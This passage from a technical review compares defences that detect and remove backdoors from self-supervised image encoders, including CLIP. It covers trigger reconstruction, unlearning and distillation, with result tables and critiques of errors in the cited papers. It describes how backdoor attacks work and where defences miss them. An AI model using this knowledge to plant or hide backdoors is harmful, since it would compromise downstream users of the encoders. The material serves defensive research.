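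Repeating MIMIC with new MINE networks would show how stable its layer weights are, but Han and colleagues report only one result for each combination.

### Using MIMIC on a clean encoder

Because a defender may not know whether an encoder has a backdoor, Han and colleagues also tested MIMIC on clean CIFAR10 encoders. They judged the loss of accuracy entirely acceptable. The last column of the table shows the accuracies they report for the encoders attacked with BadEncoder.

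| Downstream task | Clean encoder, before MIMIC | Clean encoder, after MIMIC | BadEncoder encoder, after MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 75.31% | 72.22% | 72.22% |
| GTSRB | 82.42% | 81.33% | 81.33% |
| SVHN | 57.01% | 75.32% | 75.32% |

The last two columns are identical to two decimal places. The students had different teachers, so their accuracies should differ at least slightly. Even if each pair of accuracies always fell within the same one-point range, the chance of an exact match would be roughly one in a hundred for one task and one in a million for all three. Someone most likely copied the numbers from one table to the other.

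MIMIC may still be fairly harmless to clean encoders, because a student that loses only a few points when copying a backdoored encoder would probably do about as well with a clean one. But the table is very weak evidence for this, and the 18-point gain on SVHN may not have come from a clean encoder.

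## Can a reconstructed trigger be used to unlearn the backdoor?

Fine-tuning and distillation don't use the trigger, so they depend on how clean images happen to interact with it. A defender who had the trigger could unlearn the backdoor by stamping the trigger on clean images and training the encoder to give each image the same features with and without it. The defender doesn't have the trigger, but may be able to reconstruct it from the encoder.

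The two-feature encoder used earlier shows how much training on the trigger can speed up backdoor removal. Its trigger weight $b$ starts at 5, and stamping an image adds $b$ to the output. Suppose training penalises the squared difference between the output for the stamped image and the original output for the clean one. The penalty is $b^2$ and its gradient is $2b$, so at a learning rate of 0.01 each step multiplies $b$ by 0.98. The trigger weight halves in about 35 steps, compared with about 139,000 with weight decay alone.

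Experiments with the true trigger support this. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, fine-tune a backdoored CLIP image encoder on triggered images paired with the attacker's target. This strengthens the backdoor, and the resulting change in the weights shows which direction to avoid. They then move the original weights $\theta_b$ the opposite way:

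$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_b-\alpha\,(\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b)$$

Here $\theta_{b+t}$ is the encoder with the strengthened backdoor, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. With 2,000 triggered images, this method reduced attack success from above 91% to below 2% in all nine dataset and attack combinations, and kept about 95% to 99% of the clean accuracy. The paper also reports successful repairs with reconstructed triggers, which kept over 90% of the accuracy. For a defender without the trigger, success depends largely on how good the reconstruction is.

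### Finding a trigger without labels

Trigger inversion for classifiers usually searches for one trigger per class, as Neural Cleanse does. An encoder has no classes, so the search needs a different objective.

DECREE, the detector that Feng and colleagues introduced, looks for a small pattern that makes all images look alike to the encoder. It adjusts a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

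$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

The search minimizes the sum of the mask's values while keeping the average cosine similarity between stamped images above 0.99. (Feng and colleagues print the mask with the opposite meaning, which would favour large triggers and is presumably a slip.) DECREE reports a backdoor if a pattern covering less than a tenth of the image is enough to reach that similarity.

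The smallest pattern that activates the backdoor may not be the attacker's trigger. Feng and colleagues tested white square triggers from 5 by 5 to 14 by 14 pixels, and their figures imply that DECREE's masks had only 26% to 49% of the true triggers' area. The researchers suggest that the encoder learns only part of the trigger. Detection doesn't require an exact copy, as they point out, but repair may require a closer match.

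SSL-Cleanse, the method of Zheng and colleagues, searches for a trigger that moves images into a particular group. It first sorts the clean images' features into clusters, which stand in for the unknown classes. For each cluster $i$, it then adjusts a mask $m_i$ and a pattern to minimise

$$-\cos\big(f(x_i),\,f(x_j\oplus r_i)\big)+\lambda\lVert m_i\rVert_1$$

where $x_i$ is an image from the cluster, $x_j$ is an image from another cluster, $r_i$ is the trigger under construction, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on its size. A parallel search penalises the trigger's overall strength instead of its area, in order to find faint whole-image triggers like CTRL's. If one cluster's trigger is unusually small or weak compared with the others, SSL-Cleanse treats that cluster as the target.

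The number of clusters matters. A standard method for choosing it gave 20 for ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. Zheng and colleagues averaged the clustering scores of neighbouring cluster counts to reduce noise, and got 100.

### How SSL-Cleanse unlearns the trigger

Once it has one or more suspicious triggers, SSL-Cleanse repairs the encoder as follows:

1. Copy the suspect encoder $f$ to make a second encoder $f'$. Keep $f$ frozen as a reference and train only $f'$.
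2. Take a clean image and make two randomly altered views of it, as in contrastive training.
3. Pick a suspicious trigger at random, excluding any trigger reconstructed for the image's own cluster. Add it to the second view half the time.
4. Run the first view through $f$ and the second through $f'$.
5. Adjust $f'$ to make the two feature vectors more similar, then continue with the next image.

The frozen encoder still has the backdoor, but it receives only untriggered views, so its features are a suitable target whether or not the view given to $f'$ has the trigger. Triggered views train $f'$ to ignore the trigger. On the remaining views, $f'$ learns to imitate the original encoder, which helps preserve accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that adding the trigger half the time gave the best balance between removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy.

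Detection takes about 20 minutes using 10% of the ImageNet-100 training images, and the repair then takes about seven minutes on two consumer graphics cards. The next table gives the results, with clean accuracy followed by attack success rate in each cell, both in per cent.

| Encoder | SSL-Backdoor, before | SSL-Backdoor, after | CTRL, before | CTRL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, BYOL | 83.42 / 48.32 | 82.14 / 1.14 | 83.19 / 60.47 | 82.59 / 1.96 |
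| CIFAR10, SimCLR | 84.88 / 42.19 | 83.53 / 0.58 | 80.74 / 81.84 | 79.60 / 1.15 |
| CIFAR10, MoCo v2 | 81.02 / 37.95 | 80.16 / 0.92 | 81.42 / 77.51 | 80.03 / 1.62 |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 60.57 / 33.21 | 60.24 / 0.14 | 53.33 / 45.10 | 52.65 / 0.35 |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 60.18 / 31.85 | 58.58 / 0.62 | 52.90 / 44.98 | 51.04 / 0.33 |
| ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 61.57 / 35.06 | 60.10 / 0.17 | 50.62 / 35.72 | 48.88 / 0.17 |

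Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average. After repair, the average attack success rate was 0.76% across all twelve settings. The 0.3% reported in the paper's abstract is the average for ImageNet-100 alone.

These rates are about as low as a clean encoder's would be. Even without a backdoor, a classifier whose mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong classes would score about 2% on Zheng and colleagues' measure with 82% accuracy on CIFAR10, and about 0.4% with 60% accuracy on ImageNet-100.

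The repair also carried over to other tasks. For the CIFAR10 encoder trained with BYOL and attacked with SSL-Backdoor, attack success fell from 36.55% to 1.84% on STL10 and from 38.28% to 1.03% on traffic signs. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points on STL10 and 1.0 point on traffic signs.

### The encoders that SSL-Cleanse misses

SSL-Cleanse can unlearn only the triggers that its detector finds. If the detector finds none, it classifies the encoder as clean and nothing is unlearned. When Zheng and colleagues tested it on 600 backdoored and 600 clean encoders, it detected 450 of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 74 of the clean ones. Its worst ImageNet-100 result was on SimCLR encoders attacked with SSL-Backdoor, where it detected 34 of 50.

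Zheng and colleagues don't say whether their repair results include the missed encoders, but the results probably exclude them. The average attack success rate in that SimCLR setting was 31.85% before repair. If the 16 missed encoders were typical and stayed as they were, they alone would bring the average over all 50 to about 10%, but the reported average after repair is 0.62%. A defender who ran the whole procedure on these encoders should therefore expect an average closer to 11%, with most encoders repaired and about a third unchanged.

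Even a correct detection doesn't guarantee a useful trigger, because SSL-Cleanse may flag a backdoored encoder but identify the wrong cluster. The detection score only measures whether it flagged the encoder. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which repairs classifiers, found that editing the model's response to a decoy target left the attack success rate unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues also tested only attacks that poison the training data, so their results don't show whether SSL-Cleanse works against BadEncoder. *GhostEncoder* (2023) tested it against both BadEncoder and its own attack, which spreads a changing trigger over the whole image. The paper reports that SSL-Cleanse significantly harmed performance on normal images and couldn't directly handle GhostEncoder's triggers. An independent test would be more convincing, because the paper was promoting a new attack.

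### Unlearning with DECREE and MOTH

In their mutual-information paper, Han and colleagues tested unlearning against BadEncoder. They tried one repair with DECREE's reconstructed trigger and another with an adapted version of MOTH. MOTH normally uses labels to choose pairs of classes, and it reconstructs new triggers during training. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

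| Attack | Encoder and task | DECREE's trigger | MOTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | CIFAR10, GTSRB | 72.64 / 86.05 | 56.64 / 6.95 |
| BadEncoder | CIFAR10, SVHN | 60.42 / 82.25 | 58.43 / 64.05 |
| BadEncoder | CIFAR10, STL10 | 69.32 / 88.96 | 60.41 / 26.56 |
| BadEncoder | STL10, GTSRB | 70.41 / 98.44 | 50.20 / 4.88 |
| BadEncoder | STL10, SVHN | 57.02 / 21.54 | 58.10 / 32.28 |
| BadEncoder | STL10, CIFAR10 | 82.49 / 91.40 | 71.50 / 12.85 |
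| BadEncoder | Average | 68.71 / 78.10 | 59.21 / 24.59 |
| SSL-Backdoor | Average | 65.91 / 14.71 | 63.23 / 19.28 |

Unlearning with DECREE's trigger mostly failed against BadEncoder. It worked only for the STL10 encoder tested on house numbers. Attack success averaged 89% in the other five cases, and in one of them it rose from 91.24% to 98.44%. Plain fine-tuning on the same 2,000 images reduced the average to 17.54%.

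Han and colleagues blame the quality of the reconstructed triggers. DECREE compares images with each other, which they consider weaker guidance than class labels. It also reconstructs a trigger only once, while the encoder stays fixed, so it can't adjust to whatever remains of the backdoor after training.

The training itself may also have been at fault. Han and colleagues describe it as "reducing the similarity" between clean and stamped images, the opposite of what unlearning should do. If they did this, they would have trained the encoder to respond to the reconstructed trigger. The phrase may be a slip, but it makes the DECREE result weaker evidence about reconstructed triggers in general.

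Unlearning with DECREE's trigger seems to have worked much better against SSL-Backdoor. But plain fine-tuning left a similar attack success rate, 16.94%, with accuracy 4.5 points higher, so much of the improvement may have come from further training rather than the trigger. Feng and colleagues had found no small trigger in their own SSL-Backdoor encoder, but its attack success rate was below 10%, so there was little for DECREE to find.

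MOTH weakened both attacks, but accuracy fell by 17 points after BadEncoder and nearly 10 after SSL-Backdoor. Fine-tuning weakened both attacks more and preserved more accuracy. The adaptation probably caused some of MOTH's accuracy loss, since the original method could use labels to keep the classes apart. *InverTune* (2025) tries to avoid this kind of damage in CLIP by reconstructing a trigger and then fine-tuning only the neurons most involved in the response to it.

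### How close does the reconstruction have to be?

A linear encoder illustrates why a rough reconstruction may not be enough. Suppose the backdoor is a single output $w\cdot x$, where $w=c\,e$ and the unit vector $e$ is the true trigger. Adding the trigger to an image $x$ raises this output by $c$.

The defender reconstructs a different pattern $d$, also of length 1, at an angle $\theta$ to the true trigger. Training the encoder to ignore $d$ changes $w$ only along $d$, and ends with

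$$w' = w-(w\cdot d)\,d$$

The response to the true trigger is now

$$w'\cdot e = c-c\cos^2\theta = c\,\sin^2\theta$$

At 20 degrees, 12% of the original response remains, compared with 75% at 60 degrees. If $c=5$ and ordinary features range from $-1$ to $1$, other features could outweigh the remaining response at 20 degrees (about 0.6) but not at 60 degrees (3.75).

DECREE's small masks could cause a large error of this kind. For a 10-by-10 white square, the size Han and colleagues used, the mask had about 38% of the true trigger's area. If the mask lay entirely inside the square, the angle would be about 52 degrees, and 62% of the response would remain in this example.

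Real encoders are not linear, so the formula can't predict their attack success rates. They may also respond to several quite different patterns. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested this in image classifiers by generating alternative triggers, training the classifiers to ignore them, and searching for more. On CIFAR10, three kinds of attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time after unlearning. The paper attributes this to other ways of activating the same backdoor, which remain after one trigger is suppressed.

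A search can also fail because it looks for the wrong kind of trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) point out in *UNICORN* that most inversion methods look for a small, fixed pattern of pixels and so can't recover colour filters or slight warping. UNICORN also searches for a way to transform the image so that the trigger becomes a simple pattern. Its reconstructed triggers averaged a 95.60% attack success rate across eight attacks, but it works on classifiers and requires labelled images.

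### Starting from one reported mistake

A defender may have better information if someone has already noticed an attack. In *Mudjacking*, Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024) consider a company that provides an encoder to customers. A customer finds a triggered image that their classifier misclassifies and sends it to the company, along with a correctly classified image of the same class. The company doesn't need the customer's classifier or the name of the class.

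The repair method Mudjacking first finds the trigger in the misclassified image. It covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much closer the image's features move to those of the correctly classified image. Covering the trigger should have the largest effect. The method then splits the pixels into two groups by their effect and takes the group with the larger effect as the trigger.

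Next, it trains a copy $h'$ of the encoder $h$ with three losses:

$$L_e=-\mathrm{sim}\big(h'(x_b),h'(x_r)\big),\quad L_l=-\mathrm{mean}_x\,\mathrm{sim}\big(h(x),h'(x)\big),\quad L_g=-\mathrm{mean}_x\,\mathrm{sim}\big(h'(x\oplus e),h'(x)\big)$$

Here $x_b$ is the misclassified image, $x_r$ is the correctly classified one, $e$ is the reconstructed trigger, and $x$ runs over the clean set and $x_r$. $L_e$ corrects the reported mistake, $L_l$ preserves the features of clean images, and $L_g$ unlearns the trigger.

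Liu and colleagues tested Mudjacking on a CIFAR10 encoder attacked with BadEncoder, with STL10 as the downstream task. The attack success rate, which excludes images already in the target class, fell from 99.82% to 2.39%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 76.5%. The classifier got 73.38% of triggered images right, up from 0.10%. This is strong evidence that Mudjacking repaired the encoder, and the remaining three-point gap from clean accuracy may just reflect the part of the image the trigger covers.

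The default clean set for this test had 50,000 images, as many as the CIFAR10 training set. A defender with that much clean data could train a new encoder, although repairing the old one would still take less compute. On STL10, the results levelled off once the clean set exceeded about 10% of the training data (5,000 images). The CLIP experiment is more impressive because Mudjacking used 50,000 ImageNet photographs, a tiny fraction of CLIP's training data, and reduced attack success on STL10 from 99.92% to 0.42%. Accuracy fell by about one point.

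Liu and colleagues also varied the reconstructed trigger, and their results give much more direct evidence about precision than the linear example. The table uses the CIFAR10 encoder and the STL10 task. Occlusion is the covering method described above, and the other three named methods use different ways to estimate which pixels influence the encoder's output.

| Attacker's trigger | Pattern used for unlearning | Attack success | Accuracy on triggered images |
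|---|---|---|---|
| White square | Occlusion, most of the square | 2.39% | 73.38% |
| White square | Grad-CAM, most of the square | 3.42% | 71.44% |
| White square | Saliency map, part of the square | 11.88% | 61.72% |
| White square | Guided backpropagation, part of the square | 13.56% | 61.67% |
| White square | None ($L_g$ removed) | 26.49% | 50.57% |
| Faint whole-image pattern | Mudjacking's reconstruction | 59.82% | 18.43% |
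| Faint whole-image pattern | The exact trigger | 7.35% | 71.71% |

A partial copy of the square still weakened the attack, but left several times as much of it as a nearly complete copy did. Mudjacking left most of the whole-image backdoor in place because it couldn't reconstruct the pattern. The same training with the exact trigger reduced the attack success rate from 83.14% to 7.35%.

The position of the trigger matters too. When the attacker placed the square at random, unlearning it at one fixed position left an attack success rate of 41.43%, while unlearning it at random positions reduced the rate to 3.50%. When the attacker used two differently coloured squares, repairing the encoder after one report left the rate at 38.42%. Repairing it after a second report, which showed the other square, reduced the rate to 2.32%.

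Mudjacking's main limitation is that someone must notice and report a triggered image. It can't repair an encoder before release unless testers happen to find such an image. The company also has to trust the report, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether a malicious customer could use false reports to damage the encoder.

### Where the triggered images go

Unlearning can lower the attack success rate without restoring the correct predictions. Some methods train a classifier to avoid the attacker's target class on triggered images. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains that this can move the images to another wrong class, because lowering the target's probability raises the total probability of the other classes, but not necessarily that of the correct class.

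Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same predictions and similar internal features with and without the trigger. SSL-Cleanse and Mudjacking do something similar for encoders, but Chapagain and colleagues test only text classifiers and also use class labels in training. They compare the repaired model's accuracy on triggered text with that of a model retrained on clean data. By this measure, their method was best in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack.

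Liu and colleagues saw the same problem when they retrained only the downstream classifier, adding the misclassified image with its correct label to the training data. The attack success rate fell to 0.44%, lower than with Mudjacking, but the classifier got only 11.14% of triggered images right. The encoder still produced nearly the same features for triggered images, so the classifier learned to put most of them in a different wrong class.

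Zheng and colleagues don't report accuracy on triggered images for SSL-Cleanse. The method trains the encoder to pull the features of each stamped image towards those of its clean version, which should restore the correct classes if the reconstructed trigger is accurate. But an attack success rate near 1% doesn't by itself confirm that the correct classes were restored.

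## What is gained by combining unlearning with distillation?

Unlearning and distillation have opposite weaknesses. Unlearning, which trains the encoder to ignore a reconstructed trigger, can remove the backdoor but can also shift the features of clean images, on which every downstream classifier depends. Distillation keeps clean features close to a teacher's, but a student that starts from the suspect encoder's weights can keep part of the backdoor.

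SSL-Cleanse and Mudjacking already guard against the first problem by keeping clean features close to the original encoder's. In SSL-ABD and SSLDefender, distillation is half of the method. SSLDefender's published results are among the best for encoder repair, but some of the numbers in its tables can't be right.

### Searching for the most harmful pattern

Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-ABD*, treat the repair as a min-max problem, in which one step makes the damage as large as possible and the next makes it as small as possible. The method first searches for a pattern that acts like a trigger, then removes the encoder's response to it by distilling feature vectors. One natural way to write such a problem for an encoder is

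$$\min_{f'}\;\max_{\delta}\;\mathrm{mean}_x\; d\big(f'(x\oplus\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the original encoder, $f'$ is the copy under repair, $\delta$ is a pattern of limited size and $d$ is a distance between feature vectors. The inner search looks for the pattern that moves the features furthest from where the original encoder put the clean images. The outer step trains $f'$ to bring them back.

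The two-feature encoder from earlier sections, $f=1\cdot s+5\cdot t$, shows why training also has to preserve the original features. Suppose a pattern can change either $s$ or $t$ by at most 1. Changing $t$ moves the output by 5 and changing $s$ moves it by 1, so the search finds the trigger feature $t$ and training reduces its weight. Once that weight is below 1, the most harmful pattern is one that changes $s$. If the encoder learned to ignore this pattern too, it would lose an ordinary feature. Matching the original outputs on clean images helps prevent this.

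The idea comes from work on classifiers. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) introduced I-BAU, a min-max repair method that makes no assumptions about the attack or the form of the trigger. It worked against all eleven attacks tested and, in extreme cases, needed only 100 clean images.

Zheng and colleagues, who developed SSL-Cleanse, argue that not knowing the target class makes it hard for SSL-ABD to simulate the trigger, and therefore to remove the backdoor. The objection has some merit because, without the labels available for a classifier, a defender can see only that a pattern moves the encoder's features, and many patterns can do that without leading to the attacker's target. But a search doesn't strictly need the target class, since DECREE finds small patterns that make the encoder produce similar features for all images. Zheng and colleagues don't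 test SSL-ABD, and Yang and colleagues report that it removed the backdoors inserted by CTRL and SSL-Backdoor.

Some evidence also suggests that simulated patterns can stand in for real triggers. *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (2024) repairs the encoder by aligning its features using adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead a network, because they resemble triggered images in feature space. Compared with an earlier repair called CleanCLIP, this method lowered attack success by 8.66% to 53.64%, depending on the attack, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.73%.

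### Recovering many triggers instead of one

SSLDefender, which Zhang and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025, reconstructs a trigger before repairing the encoder. Like DECREE, it relies on a backdoored encoder giving triggered images very similar features. It trains small generator networks to turn random noise into patterns, instead of adjusting the pixels of one pattern directly.

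Each generator $G_i$ has a threshold $\epsilon_i$ between 0 and 1. Let $\mathrm{sim}_i$ be the average cosine similarity between clean images after stamping with the generator's patterns. The generator's loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\epsilon_i-\mathrm{sim}_i\big)\;-\;\eta\, I\big(G_i(\delta);\delta\big)$$

where $\delta$ is now the noise, $I$ is mutual information as estimated by a MINE network, and $\eta$ sets the weight of that term. With a threshold of 0.8, patterns that produce a similarity of 0.5 incur a penalty of 0.3, and patterns that reach 0.8 or more incur none.

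The loss printed by Zhang and colleagues subtracts the negative of the similarity, so the penalty would rise from 1.3 at a similarity of 0.5 to 1.7 at 0.9. Training would then favour patterns that fail to make images alike. This is probably a sign error, because the loss comes from a method for classifiers that uses the opposite sign.

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, introduced that method and explained the purpose of the mutual-information term. They attacked a CIFAR10 classifier with one 3-by-3-pixel trigger, then reconstructed the trigger repeatedly from different random starts. The reconstructions varied widely, and many worked better than the original trigger. The classifier had generalised from one trigger to a continuous range of them, so a single reconstruction could differ greatly from the original.

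The mutual-information term makes the generator cover that range of patterns, because the mutual information between the noise input and the output is zero if the generator always produces the same pattern and high if it produces a different pattern for each input. In Qiao and colleagues' tests on 51 black-and-white triggers, unlearning a single reconstructed pattern left attack success rates between 2.4% and 51.4%, while unlearning the whole range left rates between 1.2% and 5.9%.

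SSLDefender may not get the full benefit of varied trigger patterns. Qiao and colleagues draw new patterns from the generator at every step of the repair. In Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm for SSLDefender, the search returns one trigger, which the repair stamps on all the clean images. If SSLDefender works this way, variety could help the search find a good pattern, but the encoder would unlearn only that one.

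The two methods also differ in what the defender knows. Qiao and colleagues assume that the defender knows the trigger's approximate size. SSLDefender's loss doesn't penalize size, so without a limit, the generator could succeed by covering the entire picture, which makes any encoder represent different images similarly. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they set this limit. If they used the attacker's trigger size, their defender had a considerable advantage over DECREE, which has to find the size itself.

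### The two losses

For the repair, SSLDefender makes two copies of the suspect encoder. It fine-tunes one on clean images to get a "relatively clean" teacher $f_T$. The other is the student $f_S$, which starts with the full backdoor. Let $X$ be a batch of clean images and $\Delta$ the recovered trigger. The losses are

$$L_1=\mathrm{SW}\big(f_S(X),\,f_S(X\oplus\Delta)\big),\qquad L_2=\mathrm{SW}\big(f_S(X),\,f_T(X)\big)$$

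and the student minimises $\alpha L_1+\beta L_2$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. SW is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two collections of feature vectors are.

$L_1$ unlearns the backdoor by aligning triggered features with clean ones. Both sets come from the student, so training can reduce this loss by moving the triggered features, the clean features or both. An encoder that gives every image the same features would have zero loss but be useless. SSL-Cleanse avoids this by taking the clean features from a frozen encoder. SSLDefender instead relies on $L_2$, which keeps the student's clean features close to the teacher's.

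### The sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance treats two collections of points as two piles of earth and measures how far the earth in one has to move to form the other. Finding the best way to move it is expensive for long feature vectors, but easy for plain numbers: sort both lists and match them in order. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, describes the sliced version as an average of such one-dimensional comparisons. For $n$ vectors in each collection it is

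$$\mathrm{SW}(A,B)=\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a^{m}_{(i)}-b^{m}_{(i)}\big)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of directions, $a^m_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value after projecting the vectors in $A$ onto direction $m$, and $b^m_{(i)}$ is the same for $B$.

Suppose clean pictures of a cat, a dog and a truck have the features $(0,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(4,2)$, and a backdoor moves all three to $(4,4)$ when the trigger is present. Take the horizontal and vertical directions:

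- **Horizontal:** the clean values are 0, 2 and 4, and the triggered values are 4, 4 and 4. The squared differences are 16, 4 and 0, with an average of 6.67.
- **Vertical:** the sorted clean values are 0, 1 and 2, and the triggered values are again 4, 4 and 4. The squared differences are 16, 9 and 4, with an average of 9.67.

The average over both directions is 8.17, so the distance is its square root, about 2.86. In practice, a program uses many directions. Most of the computation is projecting and sorting, so it grows only a little faster than the number of images, as *Leveraging Optimal Transport via Projections on Subspaces for Machine Learning Applications* (2023) shows. Kolouri, Nadjahi and colleagues note in *Generalized Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2019) that the sliced distance has similar properties to the full one but is much simpler to compute.

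The distance ignores which vector belongs to which image, so unlearning can reduce it to zero without repairing the encoder. Suppose the repair moves the triggered cat to $(2,0)$, the triggered dog to $(4,2)$ and the triggered truck to $(0,1)$. The two collections then contain the same three points, so the distance is zero, but a classifier would get all three triggered images wrong. SSL-Cleanse and Mudjacking avoid this mismatch by comparing each triggered image with its own clean version.

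This is probably a minor problem for $L_2$, because the student and teacher start from the same weights and will order the images in much the same way. It is a greater worry for $L_1$, because a backdoored encoder gives all triggered images nearly the same features, so their order along any direction reveals little about which image is which. A random shuffle would send about 10% of triggered images to the target class on a balanced ten-class task. With SSLDefender the share is usually lower, so the images probably don't end up at random, but only accuracy on triggered images could confirm that they return to the right classes. Zhang and colleagues say they measure this in one set of tests, but the table for those tests gives only clean accuracy and attack success.

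### Results against BadEncoder and poisoned data

Zhang and colleagues tested SSLDefender on encoders trained with SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL. The pretraining datasets were CIFAR10, STL10 and a set they call Tiny-ImageNet, whose 100 classes and image size match ImageNet-100. The repair made 500 passes over a clean set containing 5% of the test images. The table shows the results for BadEncoder. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in per cent.

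| Encoder | CIFAR10, before | CIFAR10, after | Tiny-ImageNet, before | Tiny-ImageNet, after | STL10, before | STL10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 80.98 / 98.92 | 81.16 / 0.58 | 68.32 / 97.99 | 66.04 / 2.22 | 67.04 / 96.75 | 67.39 / 1.95 |
| MoCo | 80.37 / 99.61 | 80.00 / 0.97 | 58.00 / 97.41 | 53.80 / 0.20 | 62.41 / 94.60 | 62.33 / 4.78 |
| BYOL | 83.20 / 98.99 | 84.08 / 1.89 | 70.36 / 98.58 | 64.36 / 1.01 | 72.96 / 99.98 | 73.50 / 1.86 |

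For the CIFAR10 encoder trained with BYOL, attack success fell from 98.99% to 1.89%, while accuracy rose from 83.20% to 84.08%. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the classifier mistakes a triggered image for the target class. A clean encoder with 84% accuracy and mistakes spread evenly across classes would score about 1.8%, so by this measure the backdoor is gone. Across all nine encoders, attack success averaged 1.7% after the repair, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.2 points. Nearly all of that loss came from the Tiny-ImageNet encoders, whose accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points.

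Zhang and colleagues also tested three attacks that poison the training data: SSL-Backdoor, PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder. PoisonedEncoder combines target and reference images into poisoned ones. CorruptEncoder arranges each poisoned image so that random crops are likely to pair the trigger with an object from the target class. Before the repair, the three attacks succeeded on 22% to 59% of triggered images. Afterwards, they succeeded on 3.7% on average and 8.95% at most. Accuracy fell by 10.4 points for a MoCo encoder attacked with CorruptEncoder and by 8.0 points for one attacked with PoisonedEncoder, although Zhang and colleagues describe the accuracy loss as slight.

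In another set of tests, the downstream task differs from the pretraining data, which is closer to how people use encoders. Zhang and colleagues therefore call these attacks untargeted, although BadEncoder still has a target class. The backdoored ImageNet and CLIP encoders are those that Jia and colleagues released with BadEncoder.

| Encoder | Downstream task | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
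|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 77.58% | 77.54% | 99.97% | 3.06% |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 71.22% | 64.96% | 98.87% | 5.97% |
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 82.00% | 79.58% | 98.80% | 0.63% |
| ImageNet | STL10 | 95.55% | 96.10% | 99.99% | 1.61% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 73.99% | 68.09% | 99.88% | 4.31% |
| ImageNet | GTSRB | 77.27% | 77.44% | 99.08% | 1.52% |
| CLIP | STL10 | 96.56% | 89.62% | 99.85% | 1.53% |
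| CLIP | SVHN | 70.94% | 67.02% | 99.99% | 2.03% |
| CLIP | GTSRB | 82.44% | 74.71% | 99.35% | 0.57% |

Attack success fell to 6% or less in every case. The ImageNet encoder lost accuracy only on the house-number task, but the CLIP encoder lost an average of 6.2 points across the three tasks. CLIP was trained on by far the largest and most varied collection, so it probably had the most learned information to lose.

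### Errors in the reported spreads

Each of these results is supposed to be an average over five runs, reported with a standard deviation. At least some of the standard deviations are impossible. For the CIFAR10 encoder tested on traffic signs, Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.63% with a standard deviation of 4.33. An attack success rate can't be negative, and five non-negative numbers that average 0.63 can't have a standard deviation above about 1.4.

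In their comparison with other repairs, the twelve standard deviations for SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR10 reappear in the same order for CorruptEncoder on Tiny-ImageNet. A chart of four network architectures also shows identical accuracies for all four attacks. These errors don't prove that the averages are wrong, but they remove the evidence that the averages are stable and make it more important to repeat the experiments independently.

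### What each loss contributes

Zhang and colleagues repeated the repair on the SimCLR encoders trained on CIFAR10, using each loss alone. The cells again show clean accuracy and then attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Training loss | BadEncoder | SSL-Backdoor | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.98 / 98.92 | 77.04 / 27.93 | 75.64 / 32.93 | 78.40 / 36.58 |
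| $L_1$ only | 73.54 / 0.94 | 70.33 / 4.90 | 69.75 / 3.58 | 68.63 / 7.27 |
| $L_2$ only | 79.11 / 65.27 | 75.47 / 19.96 | 71.16 / 22.89 | 74.24 / 29.62 |
| Both | 81.16 / 0.58 | 76.44 / 4.36 | 73.68 / 1.19 | 72.10 / 0.54 |

The results against BadEncoder give the clearest support for combining the two approaches. Unlearning alone reduced the attack success rate to 0.94%, but accuracy fell by more than seven points. Distillation alone lowered accuracy by less than two points but left an attack success rate of 65.27%. Training with both losses preserved the encoder's accuracy and still protected it against the attack.

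Distillation alone fails here, as the two-feature example predicts, because the student's clean features are already nearly right and there is little for $L_2$ to correct. Imitating the teacher's attention maps worked better in Han and colleagues' study, perhaps because it also changes the student's inner layers.

Adding $L_2$ to $L_1$ also lowered attack success slightly in all four cases, possibly because $L_2$ keeps the features of clean images fixed, so the student can reduce $L_1$ only by changing the features of triggered ones. Even with $L_2$, the repair lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on the encoder attacked with CorruptEncoder.

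It's harder to explain how the teacher preserves so much accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning alone reduced the accuracy of the BYOL encoder attacked with BadEncoder from 83.20% to 50.17%. Learning from a teacher that inaccurate should harm the student, yet the student that learned from the fine-tuned teacher reached 84.08%. Zhang and colleagues may have fine-tuned the teacher much more lightly than the encoder in the comparison. Alternatively, $L_2$ may be too weak to pull the student towards a bad teacher, and may mostly slow down other changes. The teacher's accuracy would help to settle this, but they don't report it.

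### How much the trigger matters

The ablation keeps the recovered trigger and varies the losses. Zhang and colleagues also kept the losses fixed and replaced the recovered trigger with three arbitrary patterns that looked similar to it. They used the BYOL encoder that was trained on CIFAR10 and attacked with BadEncoder.

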